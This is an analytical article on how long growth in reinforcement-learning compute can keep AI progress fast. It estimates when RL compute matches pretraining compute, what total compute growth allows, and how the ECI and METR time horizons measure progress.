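# How long can scaling reinforcement learning keep AI progress fast?

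## What is being forecast, and why might fast gains end?

Developers train leading language models in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model then attempts tasks, and the training procedure adjusts it to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Until late 2024, almost all the compute went into pretraining. Then OpenAI released o1, whose skill at maths and code came largely from RL, and developers began rapidly multiplying their RL compute. Much of the progress since then has come from RL.

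Analysts soon pointed out that RL compute could not keep growing so fast. It had done so only because it started small, and once it rivalled pretraining compute, it could grow no faster than total training compute. The effect this would have on AI progress is much less clear.

### How the two stages use compute

Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes 6 FLOP per token for each parameter, which is an adjustable number inside the model. By 2025 the largest training runs had used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

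At each RL step in training Phi-4-reasoning, a small Microsoft model, the model wrote eight attempts at each of 64 problems. Usually, a program then scores every attempt, and an update to the parameters makes the better attempts at each problem more probable and the worse ones less so. The next step starts from the updated model. Phi-4-reasoning went through 90 steps. The research group Epoch AI guessed that each attempt took 10,000 tokens, which makes about 460 million tokens in total. For a model with 14 billion parameters, the rule of thumb then gives 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which Epoch AI put at less than 0.01% of the compute used for pretraining.

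The score has to come from somewhere. With a verifiable reward a computer can work it out automatically, for instance by comparing a final answer with the known one or by running a program against tests. Maths and code offer such rewards in abundance, which is why RL took hold there first. (Developers also use RL with human ratings to shape a model's manner. That older practice is not what the forecasts are about.)

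The use of RL also coincided with a change in how models use compute after training. A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought, a long stretch of working, before it answers. Each token of the chain takes another pass through the network, so a chain ten times as long takes at least ten times as much compute to produce. This is inference compute, and the developer has to supply it again for every question. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that inference takes 44% of OpenAI's compute. Long chains also increase the compute needed for RL, since every training attempt is a chain of thought.

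### The argument for a slowdown

The argument starts from how little compute early RL used. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million on RL instead of $0.1 million was "enough to get huge gains". Epoch AI estimated that the RL stage of Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra took about 10²³ FLOP, under 1% of the compute used to train its base model. It estimated that the RL stage of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model about as good as o1, took 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or around $1 million. That was already about 20% of the model's pretraining compute, so RL was smaller relative to pretraining in some early models than in others.

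Next come the returns. OpenAI published charts of o1's and o3's scores on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, against what was most likely RL compute. The scores rise in roughly a straight line when the compute axis is logarithmic:

score ≈ a + b × log₁₀(RL compute)

Returns of this kind are called log-linear. Every tenfold increase in compute adds the same b points, whether spending rises from $1 million to $10 million or from $100 million to $1 billion. The line can only be an approximation, since no score can exceed 100%. When Epoch AI looked at the question in 2025, it knew of no rigorous study of scaling laws for this kind of training, but DeepSeek's published curve for R1 has about the same shape.

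Each tenfold increase in RL adds the same b points, but it costs more as RL's share of total compute grows. If RL makes up a share s of all the compute that goes into a model, ten times as much RL multiplies the total by 1 + 9s. At a share of 1%, the total rises by 9%, which a developer would hardly notice. At DeepSeek-R1's level, where RL was about a sixth of the total, it rises to 2.5 times its previous level. If RL is already half the total, it rises to 5.5 times.

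From that point on, RL compute can grow only about as fast as the whole training budget. Epoch AI estimated that the budget grows about fourfold a year, and projected that RL growth could slow to that rate within about a year. By comparison, RL compute grew tenfold between o1 and o3, which OpenAI released four months apart. Tenfold every four months is three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year, while fourfold a year is 0.6. If b stays the same, the yearly gain from extra RL compute falls to a fifth of what it was.

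This is a strong argument about RL compute. It has a good deal less to say about anything else.

### Three meanings of "runway"

People who ask how much runway RL has left may be asking any of three questions: how much longer developers can keep multiplying RL compute at the early pace, how much longer RL will keep improving models quickly, or how much longer AI progress from all sources will stay fast. The arithmetic above is enough to answer only the first question, but forecasters often use it to draw conclusions about the third.

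A hypothetical example shows how the growth of RL compute can fall much more sharply than the pace of progress. A developer's models gain 2 points on some test for each tenfold increase in RL compute, 4 points for each tenfold increase in pretraining compute, and 4 points a year from better algorithms and data. In the first year, the developer multiplies RL compute by a thousand and leaves pretraining compute unchanged. Its models gain 6 points from RL and 4 from algorithms and data, for a total of 10. Once RL compute has caught up with pretraining compute, both grow fourfold a year. RL compute then adds 1.2 points a year, pretraining compute 2.4, and algorithms and data 4, for a total of 7.6. Yearly growth in RL compute has fallen from a thousandfold to fourfold, but progress has slowed by only about a quarter. If the yearly gain from algorithms and data had meanwhile risen to 6.4 points,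 progress would not have slowed.

The slowdown is larger under more pessimistic assumptions. If pretraining adds nothing and algorithms add only one point a year, the total drops from 7 points to 2.2. The size of the slowdown therefore depends on how much other sources of progress contribute, which we can't learn from better estimates of RL compute.

There is some reason to expect pretraining to supply part of the progress if gains from RL slow. Transformer reported that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, the larger model OpenAI had released a few months before. Chips were scarce, and for a while RL offered comparable gains for a tiny fraction of the cost. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that pretraining was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up to log-linear returns". On this view, developers neglected pretraining because RL produced larger gains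 for the same money, and they will return to pretraining when RL loses that advantage.

Progress from RL may also not track RL compute. Epoch AI acknowledged that most of the early progress in reasoning models might have come from better data and algorithms, in which case it could continue after compute growth slows. Progress could also slow while compute is plentiful, if a developer has too few suitable problems to train on.

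### Two yardsticks

Any claim that progress has slowed depends on how progress is measured. Single benchmarks are poor measures because models tend to reach the top of them within one to three years. Two other measures avoid this problem.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) merges scores from 41 benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI compares benchmarks by way of the models that have taken several of them, and estimates a capability C for each model along with a difficulty D and a slope k for each benchmark. The expected score then follows an S-shaped curve:

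expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. Epoch AI fixed the scale arbitrarily by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so a model at 160 is not "7% better" than GPT-5. The scale has no maximum. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 reached a record 174 in November 2026.

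When Epoch AI launched the index, a rise of 5 points went with roughly a doubling of the time horizon (the other yardstick, described below). In one version of the index, GPT-5 nano scored 138.8 and GPT-5 mini, on a medium setting, scored 142.0. GPT-5 nano solved 8% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and GPT-5 mini solved 19%, so a gap of about three points can matter a lot on a test of the right difficulty. But a gap of one point between two models is mostly noise. The 90% interval around o3's score runs from 145.3 to 148.5, and the intervals for models of mid-2026 are about twice as wide.

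The ECI shares the faults of benchmarks, including that developers are tempted to tune their models to well-known tests. It also measures test performance, which can rise much faster than usefulness at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models, including the two at the top of the index, real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

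The time horizon expresses capability as a length of human working time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve for the model's chance of success, which falls as the human time t goes up. In its simplest form the curve is

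chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply the chance falls. When t equals h the chance is one half, and h is the model's 50% time horizon. One doubling means that the model now succeeds half the time on tasks that take people twice as long.

A model's time horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, not by how long the model can work unattended. Models usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do. A model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do every two-hour job. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

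Time horizon estimates for single models are rough, but the trend across many models is firmer. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, though a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time could also be off if METR's stronger professionals took the harder tasks, a bias that has not been tested.

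Doublings of the time horizon are not all equally hard, either. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that difficulty for AI models barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily for longer ones. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software.

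By May 2026 the best models were too capable for METR's test, which METR warned could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. One open-ended task was to design new AI evaluations. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful, although within a year performance had risen from clearly below METR's bar to borderline above it with the newest models.

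The ECI and the time horizon share a bias because both rely mainly on tasks that a computer can score. METR points out that any such task can also be used as an RL environment, which combines a task with its setting and a way to score it. Developers train hardest on the kind of task that the two measures use. So when both measures speed up together, that is weaker evidence of faster general progress than it would be if they were independent.

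### What a forecast has to assume

To estimate when RL compute will equal pretraining compute (the catch-up point), a forecaster needs a starting level and a growth rate for RL compute. Developers publish little about either. OpenAI has never disclosed o1's RL compute, and the well-known tenfold figure comes from a single pair of models. It is also unclear which compute to count. Phi-4-reasoning and Llama-Nemotron Ultra needed little RL partly because they were first trained on chains of thought from other reasoning models. Developers may also run many trial experiments for each final training run, which the published estimates leave out.

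Forecasting capability from compute requires an assumption about whether returns, measured by b, hold steady as RL grows. It also requires an assumption about algorithms, because a method that learns as much from a tenth of the attempts has the same effect as ten times the compute. RL also needs problems that are varied, hard enough to learn from and possible to score, and Epoch AI thought a shortage of them could stall scaling before the money ran out.

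A forecast of overall AI progress must also assume how well skills learned through RL transfer to other tasks. RL on maths and code might make a model much better at, say, running a research project, or it might help very little, and the same curve of RL compute is compatible with both outcomes.

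## When does RL compute catch up with pretraining compute?

Josh You made the best-known estimate, which Epoch AI published in May 2025. He estimated that if RL compute kept growing as fast as it had between o1 and o3, it could reach the scale of the largest training runs within about a year. The calculation is simple and uses only a few numbers, so readers can replace any they doubt and see how much the date changes.

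### The numbers behind the projection

The growth rate comes from a chart of AIME scores that OpenAI showed at the launch of o3, where the finished o3 has ten times the compute of o1. OpenAI's presenters did not say what kind of compute they meant. Josh You reads the axis as RL compute alone, because the chart also includes an early version of o1 that had a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and already scored around 25%. Even the best models struggled with AIME until late 2024, so a model with that little total training would probably have got almost nothing right. If the axis measured total compute, OpenAI would also have had to train many versions of o1 without most of their pretraining, which makes little sense. If You is right, RL compute grew tenfold in the four months between the two releases.

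For the starting level, Josh You used DeepSeek-R1 as a stand-in for o1. The figure of 6 × 10²³ FLOP for R1 comes from Ege Erdil, who had estimated for Epoch AI that the model generated about 2 trillion tokens during RL. Llama-Nemotron Ultra provided a second reference point, since Nvidia disclosed that its RL took 140,000 hours on H100 chips. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, and Epoch AI assumed that Nvidia got 30% of that speed in practice:

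140,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.3 ≈ 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP

We can't infer much about o1 from either model. OpenAI's model was probably larger than R1, since it cost much more to run, and RL on a larger model takes more compute per token. DeepSeek also had fewer chips, so it had more reason to save compute. But OpenAI had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023 and may have found ways to train them with less compute.

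To catch up with pretraining, RL had to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest training runs had already passed that level, and total training compute was growing about fourfold a year. Amodei wrote in a January 2025 essay that companies were working to raise RL spending to "hundreds of millions and billions" of dollars, which also suggests that RL was still well short of 10²⁶ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, R1's base model, took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and cost about $6 million. At that rate, hundreds of millions of dollars would buy roughly 10²⁶ FLOP.

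### Working out the date

Suppose RL compute starts at R and grows by r orders of magnitude a year, while the largest training run starts at P and grows by p. After t years,

log₁₀(RL compute) = log₁₀ R + r × t

log₁₀(largest run) = log₁₀ P + p × t

Setting the two equal and solving for t gives

years to catch-up = (log₁₀ P − log₁₀ R) / (r − p)

The numerator is the gap in orders of magnitude, and the denominator, r − p, is how many orders of magnitude the gap closes by each year. In January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, the gap between 6 × 10²³ and 10²⁶ was 2.2 orders of magnitude. Tenfold growth every four months makes r = 3, and fourfold growth a year makes p = 0.6. The gap would therefore close in 2.2 / 2.4 = 0.92 years, or about 11 months, which points to December 2025. Epoch AI also allowed for tenfold growth every three or five months, which gives about 8 or 15 months.

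The table shows how long RL compute would have taken, starting from January 2025, to match the largest training run, for two starting levels and four growth rates.

| RL compute grows tenfold every | RL starts at 6 × 10²³ FLOP | RL starts at 6 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8 months | 11 months |
| 4 months | 11 months | 16 months |
| 5 months | 15 months | 21 months |
| 12 months | 5.5 years | 8 years |

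At the growth rate Epoch AI assumed, RL compute gains 2.4 orders of magnitude on pretraining compute every year, so a starting level ten times lower would delay the catch-up point by only five months. A much lower growth rate could delay it far more. If the jump from o1 to o3 was a one-off and RL compute then grew tenfold a year, it would catch up in 2030.

The starting level does look too high. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) cites DeepSeek's figure of 100,000 H800 chip-hours for the RL run of R1-Zero, a sister model of R1 that learned to reason through RL alone. An H800 peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the run would have used 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP if the chips had stayed at that peak. RL runs usually get a small fraction of it. At 5–20%, a range Epoch AI used in later work, R1-Zero's RL comes to between 2 × 10²² and 7 × 10²² FLOP.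 This doesn't settle OpenAI's starting level, because R1 had its own RL run and o1 may have needed more than either. But if 6 × 10²² FLOP is closer, the projected date moves from December 2025 to about May 2026.

Josh You compared RL compute with the largest training runs anywhere, but RL catches up sooner for a developer that uses a smaller base model. Pretraining R1's base model took only about five times (0.7 orders of magnitude) as much compute as Epoch AI's figure for R1's RL. At the same growth rates, DeepSeek could have closed that gap in under four months.

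### How far each developer has got

xAI was the first leading developer to suggest that it had reached equality. The launch video for Grok 4 in July 2025 included a chart with pretraining compute in white and RL compute in orange. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, takes it to suggest that Grok 4's RL compute had reached the level of its pretraining compute. The written announcement, xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), is vaguer. It describes RL "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, which could refer to the size of the cluster and not to the total compute. As Stephanie Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reported, xAI put the increase over Grok 3 at tenfold. Grok 3 had come out in February, so RL compute at xAI grew tenfold in about five months. That is a second data point for the growth rate, and it falls within Epoch AI's range.

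Other leading developors seem to have been further behind. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* described the amount labs spent on RL as "generally small", especially compared with pretraining. In September, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) said that, until recently, pretraining had usually been 100 times as large as post-training (everything after pretraining, including RL). Epoch AI did not estimate the ratio for GPT-5, but a hypothetical example in its explanation suggests how the ratio was changing. If GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train, new reasoning techniques could match its performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. Post-training would then rise from 1% of pretraining to 10% only because the base model is smaller.

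According to Epoch AI, OpenAI did not scale RL further for GPT-5 because doing so would have required experiments and training data that the company did not have, and it was under pressure from rivals to release something. Epoch AI expected RL compute to keep growing quickly, but not for "much more than a year".

Ord judged in November 2025 that RL compute at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite caught up with pretraining compute but was probably close. A rough calculation supports this for OpenAI. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so pretraining compute stayed the same while RL compute grew. Ord puts pretraining at about 10²⁵ FLOP and supposes, as an illustration, that RL added 1% to this for o1 and 10% for o3. He also thinks GPT-5 may have had ten times as much RL as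 o3, because o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5, just as o1 does to match o3. That would make GPT-5's RL compute about equal to its pretraining compute.

If o1's RL took 6 × 10²³ FLOP, Epoch AI's starting level, then by the same steps GPT-5's would have taken 6 × 10²⁵, six times as much as its pretraining. Neither Ord nor Epoch AI thought OpenAI's RL compute was anywhere near that high. Either GPT-5's increase was much smaller than tenfold or o1's RL compute was lower, which the R1-Zero figure makes quite plausible. If o1's RL took 6 × 10²² FLOP, GPT-5's would have taken 60% as much compute as its pretraining.

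The clearest claim that RL compute has passed pretraining compute comes from Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. It released its first coding model, Composer 1, in autumn 2025. A few months later, Cursor announced in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that it had scaled RL up 20 times on the same base model, and that post-training had used more compute than pretraining. If nearly all of that post-training was RL, then RL for Composer 1 had already used at least 5% as much compute as pretraining. But Cursor would not say which base model it had used, as Simon Willison noted when Composer 1 came out, so we can't turn the ratio into an absolute amount of compute. If the base model was modest, Cursor could have passed its pretraining compute with far less than 10²⁶ FLOP of RL.

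Cursor did name the base model for Composer 2.5, a 2026 model. It is Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor's *Composer* reports that 85% of Composer 2.5's compute went into "additional training and RL" on top of Moonshot's work. The 85% includes continued pretraining as well as RL, but RL still used more than half of the total compute unless continued pretraining used at least 35% of it.

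Other developers were still using far less compute for RL than for pretraining in late 2026. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), an October report by the Chinese company Xiaomi, gives the cost of RL for two models and enough detail to estimate the cost of pretraining them. The larger model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, uses 42 billion parameters for each token, and Xiaomi pretrained it on 30 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, that took 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At $2 per chip-hour and a quarter of an H800's peak speed, pretraining would have cost about $17 million. RL cost $2.6 million, about 15% as much. Other plausible prices and speeds give ratios from 6% to 29%. For the smaller MiMo-V2.6-Flash, RL cost $0.9 million, compared with about $10 million for pretraining.

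At each step the models made about 25,000 attempts, totalling around 3 billion tokens. That is several times as many tokens as in the whole RL stage of Phi-4-reasoning. RL had grown enormously in absolute terms, but it still used much less compute than pretraining.

The projection therefore looks roughly right for the developers who scaled RL the most. xAI's RL compute may have matched its pretraining compute five months before the projection's central date, and Cursor's may have done so around that date or soon after. Outsiders have only indirect evidence about OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. RL compute at these three companies probably caught up between late 2025 and late 2026, if it has caught up at all.

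### Equal in FLOP, chip time or money?

Estimates of how much compute DeepSeek used for RL, relative to pretraining, vary widely, mostly because people count compute differently. Epoch AI estimated 20% for R1. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* puts a different model, R1-Zero, at 3.75%, measured in chip-hours. Converted to FLOP, that falls to around 1% or 2%, assuming RL ran at 5–20% of the chips' peak speed.

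RL takes more chip-hours than pretraining to perform the same number of FLOP. In pretraining, a chip can process all the tokens of a text at once. In RL, the model has to write its attempts one token at a time, and the chips must read the parameters from memory again for each token, which leaves their arithmetic units idle much of the time. Attempts also vary in length, so chips can sit idle until the longest ones finish. To avoid this, Xiaomi interrupts unfinished attempts once it has collected a batch and resumes them in the next round, but this requires processing the earlier text a second time.

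Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a developer achieves in practice. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes 15–35% for pretraining and fine-tuning, and 5–20% for RL. Its appendix uses 1–10% for RL, which shows how little people outside the companies know about it. At the midpoints of the first two ranges, a chip does half as many operations in an hour of RL as in an hour of pretraining. At the extremes, it could do anywhere from a seventh as many to a third more.

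A few developers have published their own figures. *Thomson* (2026) gives utilisation of about 85% for continued pretraining, 35% for one RL stage and 56% for another, with wide margins of error on the RL figures. These are so much higher than Epoch AI's figures that they probably use a looser definition of utilisation, but the ratio between the stages is similar. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that post-training, including fine-tuning, took about 4,000 of the 250,000 GPU-hours used to train a small model. That is 1.6% of the chip time but only 0.6% of the FLOP.

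Within RL, shares of cost can differ from shares of compute. For Xiaomi's larger model, 43.8% of RL spending went to writing attempts and 43.5% to updating the parameters. By the usual approximation, writing a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes 6, so Xiaomi got roughly a third as many operations for its money from writing as from training, ignoring discarded attempts. The remaining 12.7% went to AI graders that judged the attempts. Whether to count graders as RL compute is another choice. *Thomson* ran its graders on separate chips, so a count of training hardware could easily miss them.

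If xAI meant the Grok 4 chart to show equal chip time, Grok 4's RL might have used only half as many FLOP as its pretraining, and perhaps fewer. Token prices give another rough estimate. Developers commonly charge five times as much for tokens a model writes as for tokens it reads, as Cursor does with Composer 2.5. If the price gap reflects the difference in chip time, Grok 4's RL may have used only a fifth as many FLOP as its pretraining.

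Chip time matters more than FLOP for how long RL can keep scaling, because chip time is what developers run out of. A company that already spends half its chip-hours on RL can't multiply it tenfold cheaply, even if RL accounts for only a fifth of its FLOP. Growth therefore becomes constrained when RL and pretraining take equal chip time. While RL was still growing at its early pace, the choice of unit made little difference to the date of catch-up. A twofold gap between the two measures shifted it by six weeks, and a sevenfold gap by about four months. Once growth slows, the choice matters a great deal, since a developer that levels off at equal chip time may never reach equal FLOP.

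### What counts as RL?

Changing the unit of comparison doesn't help if it is unclear which work belongs to which stage. Llama-Nemotron Ultra was trained on chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1, and Phi-4-reasoning on chains of thought from o3-mini. Both models picked up skills that other companies had used RL to develop, but neither model's RL total includes that compute. Epoch AI raises the similar question of whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote its training data.

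The stages also overlap within a single company. Between pretraining and RL, Xiaomi gives its models a stage called mid-training, with data that includes records of agents carrying out tasks. The models learn from these by predicting the next token, as in pretraining, but the purpose is to prepare them for RL. *A technical report on Composer 2*, by Cursor's Sasha Rush, describes continued pretraining on code-heavy data before RL, partly because a lower pretraining loss led to better results from RL. For Composer 2.5, Cursor mixed another method into the RL run. *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that the company inserts a hint where the model went wrong, looks at what the model would have written with the hint, and trains it to write that without the hint. This is learning by imitation during an RL run, so its compute could reasonably be counted as either pretraining or RL.

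Trial runs also make it harder to tell when RL compute catches up. Epoch AI estimated that only about 10% of OpenAI's $5 billion research compute budget for 2024 went to the final training runs of released models. RL was the newer method and needed a lot of testing, so its share of all research compute may well have been higher than its share of final runs. If so, RL was using a large part of the available chips before the figures for any released model would have shown it.

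RL's share of compute could fall again after it catches up with pretraining. Cursor has announced a much larger model, trained from scratch with ten times the total compute, and a new base model of that size could reduce RL's share. An equal split may also not be the best one. Experiments with very small models in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) suggest that extra pretraining is the better use of compute when the total budget is small, and that RL should get a larger share as the budget grows. These results don't show the best split for a leading model, so developers may have reason to use less compute for RL than for pretraining, or much more.

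## How fast can RL compute grow after it catches up?

Once RL takes half of a model's compute, increasing RL tenfold while pretraining stays the same makes the total 5.5 times as large. The next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 9.2, and the one after that by 9.9. By then pretraining is a tiny share of the total, so RL compute can grow only as fast as total compute.

If total training compute grows fourfold a year, a developer that holds pretraining compute fixed can increase RL compute tenfold in 15 months and tenfold again in the next 19. If pretraining compute grows along with RL compute, each tenfold increase takes 20 months. The tenfold increase from o1 to o3 took four months. The table shows how long a tenfold increase takes at different growth rates of total compute, with RL's share held constant.

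| Yearly growth in total training compute | Time for RL compute to grow tenfold |
|---|---|
| 5 times | 17 months |
| 4 times | 20 months |
| 3 times | 25 months |
| 2.5 times | 30 months |
| 2 times | 40 months |

### Can total compute keep growing fourfold a year?

The fourfold figure comes from the history of large training runs, and developers have published little about those since early 2025. More is known about each company's total compute. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the capacity of OpenAI's data centres roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Newer chips do more work per watt, so computing power grew about fourfold a year, from the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips to 1.7 million.

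Spending data run further into 2026. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Historically, a dollar has bought about 30% more AI computing each year. If that still held, OpenAI's compute would be growing about fourfold a year and Anthropic's about fivefold. It may not have held in 2026, when demand pushed up the hourly price of renting chips by about 30%. Still, the two companies' compute seems to have grown about fourfold a year so far.

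The supply of chips is growing more slowly. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI have outpaced this by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Anthropic, for example, agreed to rent a data centre with the equivalent of 300,000 H100s from its competitor xAI, as part of a deal worth up to $15 billion a year.

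Anthropic and OpenAI still have room to grow their compute faster than the world's stock, but not for long. Epoch AI estimated that the two companies together used 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. In its illustration, they start with 20%, and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold, so their share reaches about 80% within five years. If the world's stock grows only 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales, they reach 80% in about three years, around the end of 2028. After that, their compute can grow little faster than the world's, and at 2.5-fold a year a tenfold increase in RL compute takes about 30 months.

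Chip production could speed up, but spending on AI chips and data centres is already enormous. Epoch AI expected it to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, or about 3% of US GDP. Once the leading developers can no longer raise their share, quadrupling compute each year would require spending to more than double annually, even with better chips. Epoch AI thinks that is feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates economic growth. It doesn't expect progress to stop abruptly, though, because even flat spending would add to the stock of chips for years.

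Money could also constrain individual companies before then. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute costs rose to 58% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. At that level, compute costs can grow only 1.7 times relative to revenue before they equal it. To keep quadrupling its compute bill every year, Anthropic therefore needs revenue to grow nearly as fast, or investors who will cover the gap. Revenue has kept up so far, rising from an annualised $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026.

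OpenAI's internal forecast for its power capacity in 2027 was in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. If that means 12 gigawatts at the end of the year, power would grow 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold. With the same improvement in chips as before, compute would grow about 3.3-fold a year, and a tenfold increase in RL compute would take 23 months. This slowdown is mild compared with the one that occurs when RL compute catches up.

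RL may do slightly better than these figures suggest, because hardware is improving fastest at the kind of work RL needs. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold, so each unit of raw compute became about 1.8 times as good at running agents. Xiaomi spent 44% of its RL budget on writing attempts. If the cost of that part alone fell by a factor of 1.8, the same money would buy about a quarter more RL. That equals about two months of growth if RL compute grows fourfold a year.

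### Most Claude models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP

These figures describe whole companies, whereas the forecasts of a slowdown are about final training runs. In December 2026, many of those runs turned out to be smaller than outsiders had thought. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. He said most of the Claude models released that year, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many had used considerably less. He clarified that this includes RL, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

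If Anthropic's RL compute had started at 6 × 10²² FLOP in January 2025, the lower of the two starting levels considered earlier, and grown tenfold every four months, RL compute alone would have passed 10²⁶ FLOP by February 2026. So unless Anthropic started much lower, RL compute for most Claude models stopped growing that fast before it reached 10²⁶ FLOP.

A shortage of money doesn't explain this. At $2 per chip-hour and a quarter of an H100's peak speed, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $220 million. If half of the FLOP go to RL, and RL runs at half the speed of pretraining, the cost rises to about $330 million, or 3% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. Ten times as much RL would add $2 billion. That is a lot for one model, but Anthropic could afford it, so it presumably had better uses for the chips.

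The 5.5-fold increase at equality is therefore less of a barrier than it sounds. It applies to the compute for one run, and when that run takes a few per cent of a company's compute, the company can make room for the increase by cutting something else. Forecasters who assume that final runs already use most of the available compute will put the end of fast RL growth too early. They will also go wrong if they assume that models can't improve much without larger runs, since the Claude models that McCandlish described improved without them.

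*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's pretraining losses. In it, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, argued that better algorithms have contributed so much that total training compute is now a much poorer guide to capability than pretraining loss, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A developer might even stay at the frontier without a single run above 10²⁶ FLOP. But Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and RL all need so much of it. On this view, slower growth in compute would still hurt progress, largely by limiting what researchers can try, and the size of the final run would be a poor measure of the harm.

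There are two reasons not to read too much into the statement. First, McCandlish said "most" models, so the largest ones may have used more. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks Mythos and Fable may well have, and probably Opus 5.5 too. Second, Anthropic's biggest runs may still be growing about fivefold per generation. That is the growth implied if Nesov is right about two figures: 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which he works with for Fable 5, and 1.5 × 10²⁷, his guess for Anthropic's next large model, whose pretraining the company postponed to January 2027.

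The compute counted for one run can also leave out earlier work that the run depended on. Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8 learned partly from the outputs of the larger Mythos 5. A model trained this way takes little compute only because the developer has already trained a larger one.

### Taking compute from experiments or users

A developer could also expand RL training by taking compute from its other work. Epoch AI found that final training runs took only 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development (R&D) compute spending in 2024. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, both Chinese companies. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released.

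MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public. Epoch AI compared it with the estimated cost of training the models they released about a quarter later. The results are rough. About 40% of MiniMax's training cost came from a single video model, Hailuo 02, and without the Hailuo family, final training runs' share of the company's R&D compute spending falls to about 12%. The estimates are also in dollars, and final runs account for a larger share of FLOP than of dollars because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often. But a developer that wants to reassign chips cares about chip time, which dollars measure decently.

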